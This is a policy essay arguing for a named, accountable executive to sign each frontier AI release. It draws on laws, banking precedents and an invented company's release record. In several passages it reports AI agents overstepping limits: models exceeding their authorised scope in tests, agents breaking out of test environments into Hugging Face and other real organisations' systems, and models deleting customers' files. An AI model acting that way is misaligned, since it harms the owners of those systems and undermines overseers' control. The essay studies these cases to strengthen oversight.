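California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers their internal governance, and a report when they release a new frontier model. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027, follows California's approach. An earlier version, which the legislature passed in June 2025, would have required developers to designate senior staff as responsible for compliance.

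The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is different because executives signed it themselves. They committed their companies to internal risk controls, independent audits and board oversight of safety.

| Rule | Must a named person sign each release? | Who faces a penalty? |
|---|---|---|
| EU code and AI Act | No | The company, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
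| California, SB 53 | No | The company, up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | No | The company, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
| White House accord | No, although executives signed the accord | Nobody, because it is voluntary |

California's maximum fine for one violation is at most 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue, because the state's definition of a large developer starts at $500 million in yearly revenue. The EU's maximum is 15 times that share. The person who approved the release does not pay either fine.

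### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model to the public in October 2026. On 28 September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had shelved it. Reuters, relaying the report, said the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. In November OpenAI listed the model among those it holds back when it needs "more time to meet our safety standards".

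| Question | What is public |
|---|---|
| What did the company decide? | To hold back the planned public release |
| Why? | The model overstepped its authority in tests, and OpenAI wanted more time |
| How often did it do so, and in which tests? | No figures appear to be public |
| What did the Safety Advisory Group recommend? | Apparently not public |
| Who took the decision? | Apparently not public |
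| Did anybody object? | Apparently not public |

On paper, the decision to stop the launch belonged to Sam Altman, the chief executive, or someone he had designated, but the board could also have imposed it. The public record fits either possibility, though they would suggest quite different things about the company.

OpenAI has not obviously broken a promise here. It undertook to publish its reasoning for "major deployments", and California requires a report when a developer releases a model, so a decision to hold a model back produces less public explanation than a decision to launch it. If OpenAI releases the model next year, outsiders will want to know whether it repaired the fault or changed its mind about how much the fault mattered. They could tell only by comparing the reasons for the two decisions, and OpenAI has explained its decision to hold the model back in a single phrase.

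The shelving also applied only to public release. OpenAI treats internal use as a separate stage with its own review, and a model can be useful and dangerous inside a company for months before customers see it. The public statements about the October release do not establish what staff could do with the model in the meantime.

Seven weeks earlier, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that new test results and expert assessments had "led us to conclude last night" that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra. The announcement specifies the night of the judgement but not who made it, since "us" could mean the chief executive, the advisory group or a meeting of twenty people.

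More of the evidence may come out. On the day of the *Journal*'s report, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which calls for structured safety documentation before any company continues a frontier training run of the kind OpenAI had paused. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a risk is acceptable. Aviation and nuclear power use safety cases, and OpenAI treats the standard in those industries as an aspiration.

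Outsiders will also see more of how OpenAI works. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will get access to OpenAI's models, source code, monitoring systems and staff. They will study how models behave and how well safeguards hold, so they could find a fault without learning who had accepted it. In the same week in November, California sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" and a culture that put growth before safety. A lawsuit could force the company to hand over minutes and emails that no framework requires it to publish.

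### Two precedents from technology regulation

In 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, fined Facebook $5 billion over privacy. Its order also required Mark Zuckerberg and Facebook's designated compliance officers to certify separately each quarter that the company was complying with a required privacy programme. Anyone who signs a false certificate faces civil and criminal penalties. Facebook also had to review the privacy risks of every new or modified product before launch and document its decisions.

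No AI developer has to do both of these things. But the certificate covers a whole programme, not any particular launch. The FTC's usual wording for such certificates also lets a signatory rely on experts if the reliance is reasonable, and Carlos Abarca's reliance on others at TSB fell short of that standard. In May 2023 the FTC alleged that Meta had not fully complied with the order, citing gaps that an independent assessor had found in its privacy programme. The FTC proposed remedies against the company. No case against Zuckerberg over a certificate appears to have followed, so the penalty for a false one remains untested.

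The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 has a narrower rule. When Ofcom, the communications regulator, demands information from an online service, it can require the company to name a senior manager who can ensure that it complies. If the company then commits an offence, such as knowingly giving false information, a named manager who failed to take all reasonable steps to prevent it also commits an offence. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

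This manager is responsible only for the company's answers to the regulator, not for the safety of the product. The duty is modest, but it is aimed at honest records, and an investigator can check an answer against the company's files more easily than she can judge whether a launch was wise. The duty is harder to enforce against companies abroad. In October 2025 Ofcom fined the American message board 4chan £20,000 for ignoring its information requests, after the site's lawyer had said it would not pay such fines. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and several American developers have offices there, so enforcement would be a more credible threat to them.

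### Proposals for personal liability

California's Senate Bill 1047, a 2024 predecessor of the present law, would have required developers of the largest models to submit a yearly compliance statement signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior. An early draft required the statement to be made under penalty of perjury. Start-up investors warned that founders could go to prison over predictions that turned out wrong, and Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, replied that perjury requires a deliberate lie. Legislators removed the perjury provision anyway, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, mainly because it singled out models by their size and cost.

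The idea returned after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. On 1 October, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would create civil and criminal liability for hacking by AI agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, a business that uses an agent would be liable if it knowingly ran one that recklessly caused damage. A developer would be liable if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.

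Murphy said that the bill would make the heads of big AI companies develop responsibly "or face prison time". That may overstate what the bill does. According to MeriTalk, it targets developers and operators, which are usually companies, and companies cannot be imprisoned. Prosecutors would still have to connect an individual with the missing safeguard. If the approval reads "we concluded", they would have the same problem British regulators had before 2016.

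Giorgos Tsetis, an investor in Anthropic and xAI who ran the hair growth supplement company Nutrafol, wants the law to hold individual executives accountable. Tsetis (2026) argues in *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change* that AI executives stand to make billions from decisions whose dangers fall on other people, while their companies treat fines as "just another line item". He would penalise leaders who knowingly ship a seriously risky system, starve their safety teams of money, ignore warnings or hide problems, but he would not punish every failure. He leaves open whether the penalties should be civil or criminal.

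His main evidence is his own experience. He writes that personal liability made him worry about dangers that were not on the checklist and insist that problems reach him early. One successful founder's memory is weak evidence, though he is arguing for a rule that could reduce the value of his own investments. His account roughly matches what the bankers in Australia told researchers about their regime.

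Common Dreams' *If the AI Executives Are Driving Drunk, We Should Nail Them for It* argues instead for prosecuting executives under existing criminal law, based on distrust of the people who would run an AI regulator. It says that states can prosecute without the federal government and that ordinary disasters such as wrecked bank records are far more likely than human extinction. Prosecution doesn't require a competent regulator, but it has to wait until after a disaster, and it gives nobody a reason to look at the record of a release that went well.

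The political objection is that liability would slow American companies. Many Republicans put competition with China first, and President Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI rules, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. Tsetis replies that accountability helped him win customers' trust. That argument is stronger for pills, which people choose to take, than for AI models built into software they cannot avoid.

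Developers also have some influence over who bears the loss. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes a large provider whose terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes, which would leave a bank manager with even less help from her supplier. OpenAI has argued that democratic governments, not private companies alone, must ultimately determine accountability mechanisms. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have helped people sue companies but placed no special duty on executives.

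The most important choice in any of these proposals is what the executive must have known. American food and drug law, which governed Tsetis's old business, can be very strict. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over a rat-infested warehouse, although he had delegated the cleaning to subordinates. Prosecutors did not have to prove that he intended any harm, only that he had the authority to prevent the problem and did not. He was fined $250. Tsetis's own proposal mostly depends on what executives knew, so it would give AI executives the same reason as bank managers to keep warnings out of writing.

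The "reason to know" test in the Hawley–Murphy bill avoids some of this, since a developer that never asked whether its agent could hack would have a weak defence. The test resembles the British test of reasonable steps, but it applies to the developer as a whole, and only to hacking. It would not cover an executive who approved a model that helped somebody make a biological weapon, even if records clearly showed that she knew it could.

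## How a named executive for each release would work

The design below applies the Senior Managers Regime, part by part, to individual release decisions at an invented company called Ashdown. No law or company policy requires this design. Ashdown trains frontier models in California, sells them worldwide, has a small London office and changes its models most weeks.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) is the closest published proposal. It would attach a named person to every consequential AI decision. Before anyone acted on a decision, a written record would show who supplied the evidence, who challenged it, who decided, and whether the company could still stop or undo the decision. The company would later add the outcome. Rosenbacke and colleagues think one developer could start publishing such records without waiting for its rivals. Nobody has tried this yet,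 so the design for Ashdown relies more on what happened in banking.

| Part of the Senior Managers Regime | Ashdown's version |
|---|---|
| Senior management function | The accountable executive for one release |
| Statement of responsibilities | One page with the executive's name, the start date and the powers that come with the job |
| Responsibilities map | A list of who took the decisions leading up to the release, such as which tests to run |
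| Handover note | A list of known faults in every model still in use |
| Reasonable steps | The same test, covering what the executive did before signing and afterwards |
| Senior Manager Conduct Rule 4 | A duty to tell an outside checker about anything that undermines the record |

The Prudential Regulation Authority expects banks to remove a project from a manager's statement once it is finished. A release is not finished on launch day, so Ashdown's executive would stay responsible until the company withdrew the model or a successor took over.

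### What counts as a release

Ashdown needs a signature when it does any of four things:

- It offers a new model.
- It updates a model enough to change what the model can do in a dangerous area.
- It weakens a safeguard, for example by loosening a filter or opening a restricted model to more customers.
- It lets AI agents use a model inside the company.

Weakened safeguards are easy to miss because the model stays the same, but removing a filter in response to customer complaints can have a greater effect than releasing a new model.

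Internal use belongs on the list because the agents that broke into Hugging Face came from OpenAI's own training runs and tests, so a signature at the public launch would have come too late. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), California's case against the company alleges that it endangered the public by developing and testing capable models without adequate safeguards. Ashdown therefore counts a test run as internal use if the agents can run code on a network, even one that staff believe is sealed.

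Rosenbacke and colleagues would go further, because a release is the last of potentially hundreds of decisions. They want records of, for example, which tests a company ran and which incidents it classed as minor. OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. These decisions matter, but an executive who had to sign hundreds of them would soon stop reading, as happened with the annual certificates that firms described as a formality. Ashdown asks for one signature per release and lists the earlier decisions beside it, each with the name of the person who made it.

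### Signing when releases come weeks apart

Even one signature per release could become routine. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that developers update their models almost weekly and that future models may learn continually. He concludes that governments should regulate the company instead of the model.

That is a good argument against defining "the model" in law, but a company still makes decisions about particular changes. Ashdown handles frequent updates by letting each signed record set limits for later ones. An update can go out under the existing signature if it adds no new tools, weakens no safeguard and raises no score on a danger test by more than three percentage points. If Ashdown makes 50 changes a year and 44 stay within the limits, the executive signs full records for the other six.

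Staff have to measure those three points from the last signed version. If they compared each update only with the version before it, ten updates that each added two points would all pass, and the model would end up 20 points higher. Each signature also expires after 90 days, so a model that learns continually still gets a regular review.

Two further rules keep the signature from becoming a formality. The evidence must be complete three working days before the executive signs, because TSB's departments received a two-page test summary the evening before the board met. The executive must also write the reasons herself, because eleven of TSB's twelve attestations were identical.

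Ashdown publishes the number of decisions that changed after a challenge, which Rosenbacke and colleagues consider the most revealing number. If it is zero after 20 releases, either the testers were never right or nobody listened to them. The company could inflate the number by making trivial concessions, so it is useful for prompting questions but a poor target.

### Whom to name

| Candidate | Advantage | Drawback |
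|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Can certainly stop the launch | Knows little about individual tests, and may already have announced the date |
| Head of product | Decides what the model may do and who gets it | Has pay and reputation riding on the launch |
| Head of safety | Understands the test results best | Would approve work that she is supposed to check, and may not have the power to stop it |

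The head of safety is the worst of the three choices, despite seeming the natural one. Banking rules require the chief risk officer to be independent, and a bank would not ask that officer to approve its loans as well. If the head of safety signed for the launch, the company would lose its main internal critic and have a reason to appoint somebody agreeable.

Developers have often left unclear who owns a risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve developers on how well they define this, and nine got 25% or less. Only Microsoft explicitly designated risk owners. The reviewers could not tell whether Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer owned the risks or only advised on them. The developers did better at describing how they make go/no-go decisions, so several had a decision procedure but no clear risk owner.

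At Ashdown, the head of product is accountable for most releases, and the chief executive for any model whose results come close to the company's danger threshold. The head of safety writes a separate opinion and can order a pause.

The head of product needs power to match the responsibility she signs for, so the board gives her the right to delay or withdraw a model without anyone's permission. If the chief executive orders a launch that she has refused, he signs in her place and her refusal stays in the record. This rule matters most when the launch date is already public, because the person applying the pressure then takes on the responsibility.

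Rosenbacke and colleagues regard a power to stop a model as unproven until someone has used or tested it. Ashdown therefore switches customers back to an older model twice a year and records how long it takes. It could not withdraw a model this way if it had published the weights (the numbers that make the model work), because anyone could keep a copy. The chief executive signs any release that includes published weights, and only after every test is complete.

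### Would the executive become a scapegoat?

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that a person can protect a machine by absorbing the blame when a complex system fails, even if that person had little control over it. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators misread the situation, partly because the control room had no direct indicator of an important water level, and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had known for weeks about a clogged pipe and had chosen not to shut down the reactor, but the headlines blamed human error. Another is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors. Airbus had recognised the problem and begun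 replacing the sensors, but not yet on that aircraft. American news reports focused on the pilots.

The operators in Elish's cases had to react within minutes to systems that other people had designed. An executive who can postpone a launch for a month has far more control. But a head of product who cannot see the test reports, or cannot move the date, is in much the same position as the operators. This is why she has the power to stop the launch, and why anyone who overrules her has to sign instead. The company also remains liable for its own failures, so it gains little by blaming her.

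Elish expects blame to be misplaced soon after a highly publicised accident. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, and by then investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. A regulator should therefore finish its investigation before it comments on the executive. It cannot stop newspapers from printing the executive's name, which Ashdown publishes with each release. That is a burden on her, but if the name were secret, outsiders could not tell whether the company had chosen someone with any authority.

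### Was the decision really collective?

A committee will often discuss and vote on a release, and naming an executive does not prevent that. The Prudential Regulation Authority considers individual accountability compatible with collective decisions. In its example, executives who want approval for a riskier lending strategy give the board incomplete and misleading information, and the chief executive suppresses doubts. The board approves the strategy, and six months later the bank breaks the rules. The regulator would look mainly at the executives, even though the board took the vote.

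Addleshaw Goddard thinks a senior manager who uses AI in her own business area is also unlikely to escape responsibility by pointing to the people in charge of IT or risk.

At Ashdown, every committee member writes down a position before the meeting. The accountable executive answers for what she knew, what she told the committee and what she did after the vote. If the committee outvotes her, she can refuse to sign, and the chief executive then has to decide whether to sign himself.

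The objection is partly right, because hundreds of people build a frontier model, and a fault can come from a choice about training data that nobody recognised as important. If no competent executive would have found the fault, only the company should be liable.

### Would good people refuse the job?

Some bankers reportedly turned down senior roles when the British regime began. But researchers in Australia found little sign of excessive fear under rules that did not fine individuals. Neither finding applies directly to AI developers, whose executives have many other job offers.

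The bigger danger is that careful people refuse to sign and careless people accept. Ashdown reduces this risk by letting only members of its executive committee sign, so the company cannot give the job to a junior manager who will agree to anything. It also reports every refusal to the outside checker. If three qualified executives decline to sign for a model, the board should know before the launch.

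Executives who accept the role may become too cautious. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this with a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing the sickest patients. An executive could protect herself by delaying a model that would help hospitals or find security holes before criminals do. The best safeguard against this is to judge her decision rather than its outcome, and to pay her legal costs unless she acted dishonestly. Even then, some delays will do more harm than they prevent, and nobody has measured how often that would happen.

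### The release record

Suppose Ashdown wants to release a model called Ashdown 4 while its outside testers are still working. An attestation of the kind that Carlos Abarca signed at TSB might read:

> The outside testers are ready for the launch of Ashdown 4. They have confirmed to me that they will finish their remaining work by then, and I am satisfied with this.

Here is the same release in the form that Ashdown requires. All the figures are invented.

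| Part | What the executive signs on 8 May |
|---|---|
| Decision | I approve Ashdown 4 for public release on 12 May as a chat model. Only 2,000 customers get agent mode, in which it can run code. |
| Completed tests | I have read these results. The model completed 21 of our 60 cyberattack tasks. Our danger threshold is 30, and Ashdown 3 completed 12. In agent mode it exceeded its permissions in 9 of 1,500 tasks (0.6%). |
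| Expected tests | The outside testers have finished 40 of their 100 tasks and expect to finish on 22 May. I do not know what the other 60 will show. |
| Departures from the test plan | The outside testers had 6 working days, not 15, because we kept the launch date. We ran the agent tests on a version from 24 April. We repeated 300 of them on the final version, and it exceeded its permissions in 3 (1%). That is too few to show whether it is worse. |
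| Dissent and answer | Our lead cyber tester sees a 40% chance that better tools would take the model past our threshold. She may be right, so I have restricted agent mode. I have not delayed the chat version, because it cannot run code. |
| Earlier release | Ashdown 3 twice deleted customers' files because a permission check was missing. We have added the check and a test for it. |
| What would reverse the decision | I will withdraw agent mode within 24 hours if the outside testers find that the model has reached our threshold, if it exceeds its permissions in more than 1.5% of sampled tasks in any week, or if it breaks into any outside system. The head of safety can also withdraw it. In our rehearsal this took 3 hours 40 minutes. |
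| Attached reports | Full results including failed runs, the outside testers' letter, and the lead cyber tester's own note. |

A reader can now see the weak point in the decision. The chat version cannot run code, but a customer can copy code from it and run it elsewhere, so restricting agent mode does not fully resolve the lead tester's concern. A committee member could raise this on 8 May, whereas the short attestation contains no details she could dispute.

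The row on the earlier release is based on TSB's early move of some services, including its mobile app and cash machines, to the new platform. In October 2017 Abarca and other executives reported that testing had missed some of the faults that caused problems with these services, such as configuration errors. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, TSB did not reassess its supplier in light of those problems, and configuration errors were among the faults that locked customers out the following April.

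The signed part is about 300 words long, because TSB's 972-page memorandum shows that length gives little protection. The attachments can be as long as necessary.

The form cannot guarantee honesty, since the lead tester might say 40% in conversation and write 10%. To reduce that risk, she writes her own entry, and the executive cannot edit it. The system dates every entry so that a company cannot add the challenge after the decision to show that it listened, a fault that Rosenbacke and colleagues describe. The public summary leaves out the tester's name, but the outside checker can see it.

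### Who checks the record

| Checker | What it can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor | Compare a sample of records with the underlying files | Ashdown chooses and pays it |
| Inspector on site | Talk to testers while they still remember what they thought | Can warn but not stop a launch |
| Regulator | Demand documents and impose penalties | Usually arrives late, and may lack technical staff |

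Some of this is already under way. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI committed to giving outside evaluators permanent access, which under Anthropic's plan would be comparable to employees' access. Rosenbacke and colleagues would also give an outside supervisor the power to stop a release.

Ashdown would do best with an on-site inspector who reports to a regulator. The inspector would examine one record in five, chosen at random, and interview the testers behind it. Suppose one release in a hundred fails, and a failure exposes a hidden doubt 30% of the time. An executive who hides a doubt then has a 0.3% chance of exposure per release. If the inspector finds 60% of the hidden doubts in the records she examines, random checks alone raise that chance to 12%, forty times as high. Because she also checks releases that go well, the executive has a reason to be candid about those too.

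Ball proposes that private bodies, authorised and overseen by government, inspect and certify developers who opt in. Certified developers would be protected from certain lawsuits when customers misuse their models. Ball includes safeguards to stop certifiers from competing by lowering their standards, but developers would still have some reason to prefer a lenient one. The protection would also prevent some of the lawsuits that force companies to hand over internal emails. If a government adopted his scheme, it could make a signed record for every release a condition of the protection.

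### Reasonable steps when nobody fully understands the model

Ball writes that researchers do not fully understand how AI systems work or how to control them. An executive therefore could not follow a rule that required her to foresee everything a model might do. She can still be expected to know which questions the tests left open, limit the release accordingly, and watch what happens afterwards. Australian company law similarly protects directors' business judgements only if they are informed.

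Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that a review after something goes wrong should ask whether the company disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty, answered warnings in writing and left the critic alone. These are good questions because an investigator can answer them from documents and interviews. But a reckless executive could pass all four by writing "I accept the risk" under every warning. Ashdown therefore adds that nobody may release a model that has reached the danger threshold until the safeguards for that threshold are ready, even if an executive accepts the risk.

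What counts as reasonable will also change with events. In early 2026 an executive might have assumed that agents in a sealed test environment would stay there. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests and found three cases, later four, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. An executive who has not ordered a similar search by now has a much weaker defence. The Prudential Regulation Authority includes staying aware of relevant outside developments among the steps a manager might take.

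Unexplained results need their own rule, given what OpenAI's engineers saw in May. At Ashdown, a named person has to explain each one by a fixed date, and the release record lists any that are still unexplained.

### Sanctions that fit

| What happened | Sanction |
|---|---|
| The executive recorded the doubts, limited the release and was still wrong | None |
| She signed without reading the attached reports | A fine based on her pay |
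| She left out a doubt that she knew about | A larger fine and a ban on signing releases |
| She signed a statement that she knew was false | A ban, and prosecution in serious cases |
| The company released a model without a signature | A fine for the company and for whoever ordered the release |

The size of a fine based on pay depends on what counts as pay. The Prudential Regulation Authority set Abarca's fine at 15% of his income before applying a discount, and it counts all benefits from the job, including deferred ones. For an executive who receives a salary of £200,000 and £20 million in shares in the same year, a 15% fine would be £30,000 on the salary alone but £3.03 million on everything. Even the wider definition might miss a founder whose old shares rise by a billion pounds, because that gain is not pay. For founders, a ban on signing releases would probably hurt more than a fine.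 Ashdown must not reimburse fines, or its shareholders would bear the penalty.

### Executives in other countries

British banking rules can already apply to senior executives based abroad. The Prudential Regulation Authority's examples of group executives who are likely to need its approval include those "tasked with the launch of a major new product" in the UK market. Ashdown's head of product in California would fit that description well.

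AI developers, unlike banks, do not need a licence to operate in Britain, so Parliament would have to make a named executive a condition of offering a frontier model in the UK. The regulator might struggle to collect a fine from somebody in California, as Ofcom's dispute with 4chan suggests, but it could threaten to cut off the company's access to British customers. A developer might respond by releasing its models in Britain later, or not at all.

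Ashdown would probably prefer to name the head of its London office, who would be easy to reach but neither sees the test reports nor decides on the launch. She would be what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a decision she did not control. It would be better to name the head of product and give the head of the London office only the power to cut off British users.

A British rule also could not control Ashdown's internal tests in California, even though an agent that escaped from one could attack a British hospital. American law could regulate those tests. California already requires a report with each new frontier model, and its legislature could require the report to name the person who approved the release.

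### Where banks and AI developers differ

TSB's customers noticed the failure almost immediately, and everybody knew which bank was responsible, but a model's harm may appear much later. Somebody could use Ashdown 4 to plan an attack that happens two years after the release, after the head of product has left and the company has deleted the conversation. Ashdown should keep its release records for longer than the six years British regulators propose for old statements of responsibilities, and the executive's accountability should continue after she leaves.

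Other harms are spread too thinly for anyone to notice. If a model gives slightly bad medical advice to ten million people, each may put the result down to bad luck. Tracing the cause is also harder when an attacker uses three companies' models, or alters one that anyone can download. An investigator may never be able to show that one release caused the damage.

AI releases also differ from banking failures in that they could cause irreversible harm. TSB could compensate its customers, but no payment would make up for a pandemic. For the gravest dangers, the power to stop a release therefore matters more than punishing someone afterwards.

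AI developers are easier to supervise than banks in one respect. Only a few firms build frontier models, so a regulator could put an inspector in each.

The most awkward difference from banking is that AI developers have no detailed rulebook, and the duty of responsibility applies only after a firm has broken a rule. Developers mostly write their own safety frameworks, and if a regulator punished executives for breaking them, companies would have a reason to make them vaguer. Courts and legislators also have not settled basic questions, such as whether a company should be liable for what its AI agent does even when the company was not at fault.

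An early version of the regime for AI should concentrate on the record of each launch decision. Without a settled rulebook or proof that the model harmed anybody, a regulator can still establish that a signature is missing, that a statement is false or that the executive left out a tester's warning. This would leave some bad decisions unpunished, including a reckless launch with a complete and honest record. Rules about the launches themselves could follow once regulators had read enough records to know what a careful launch looks like.
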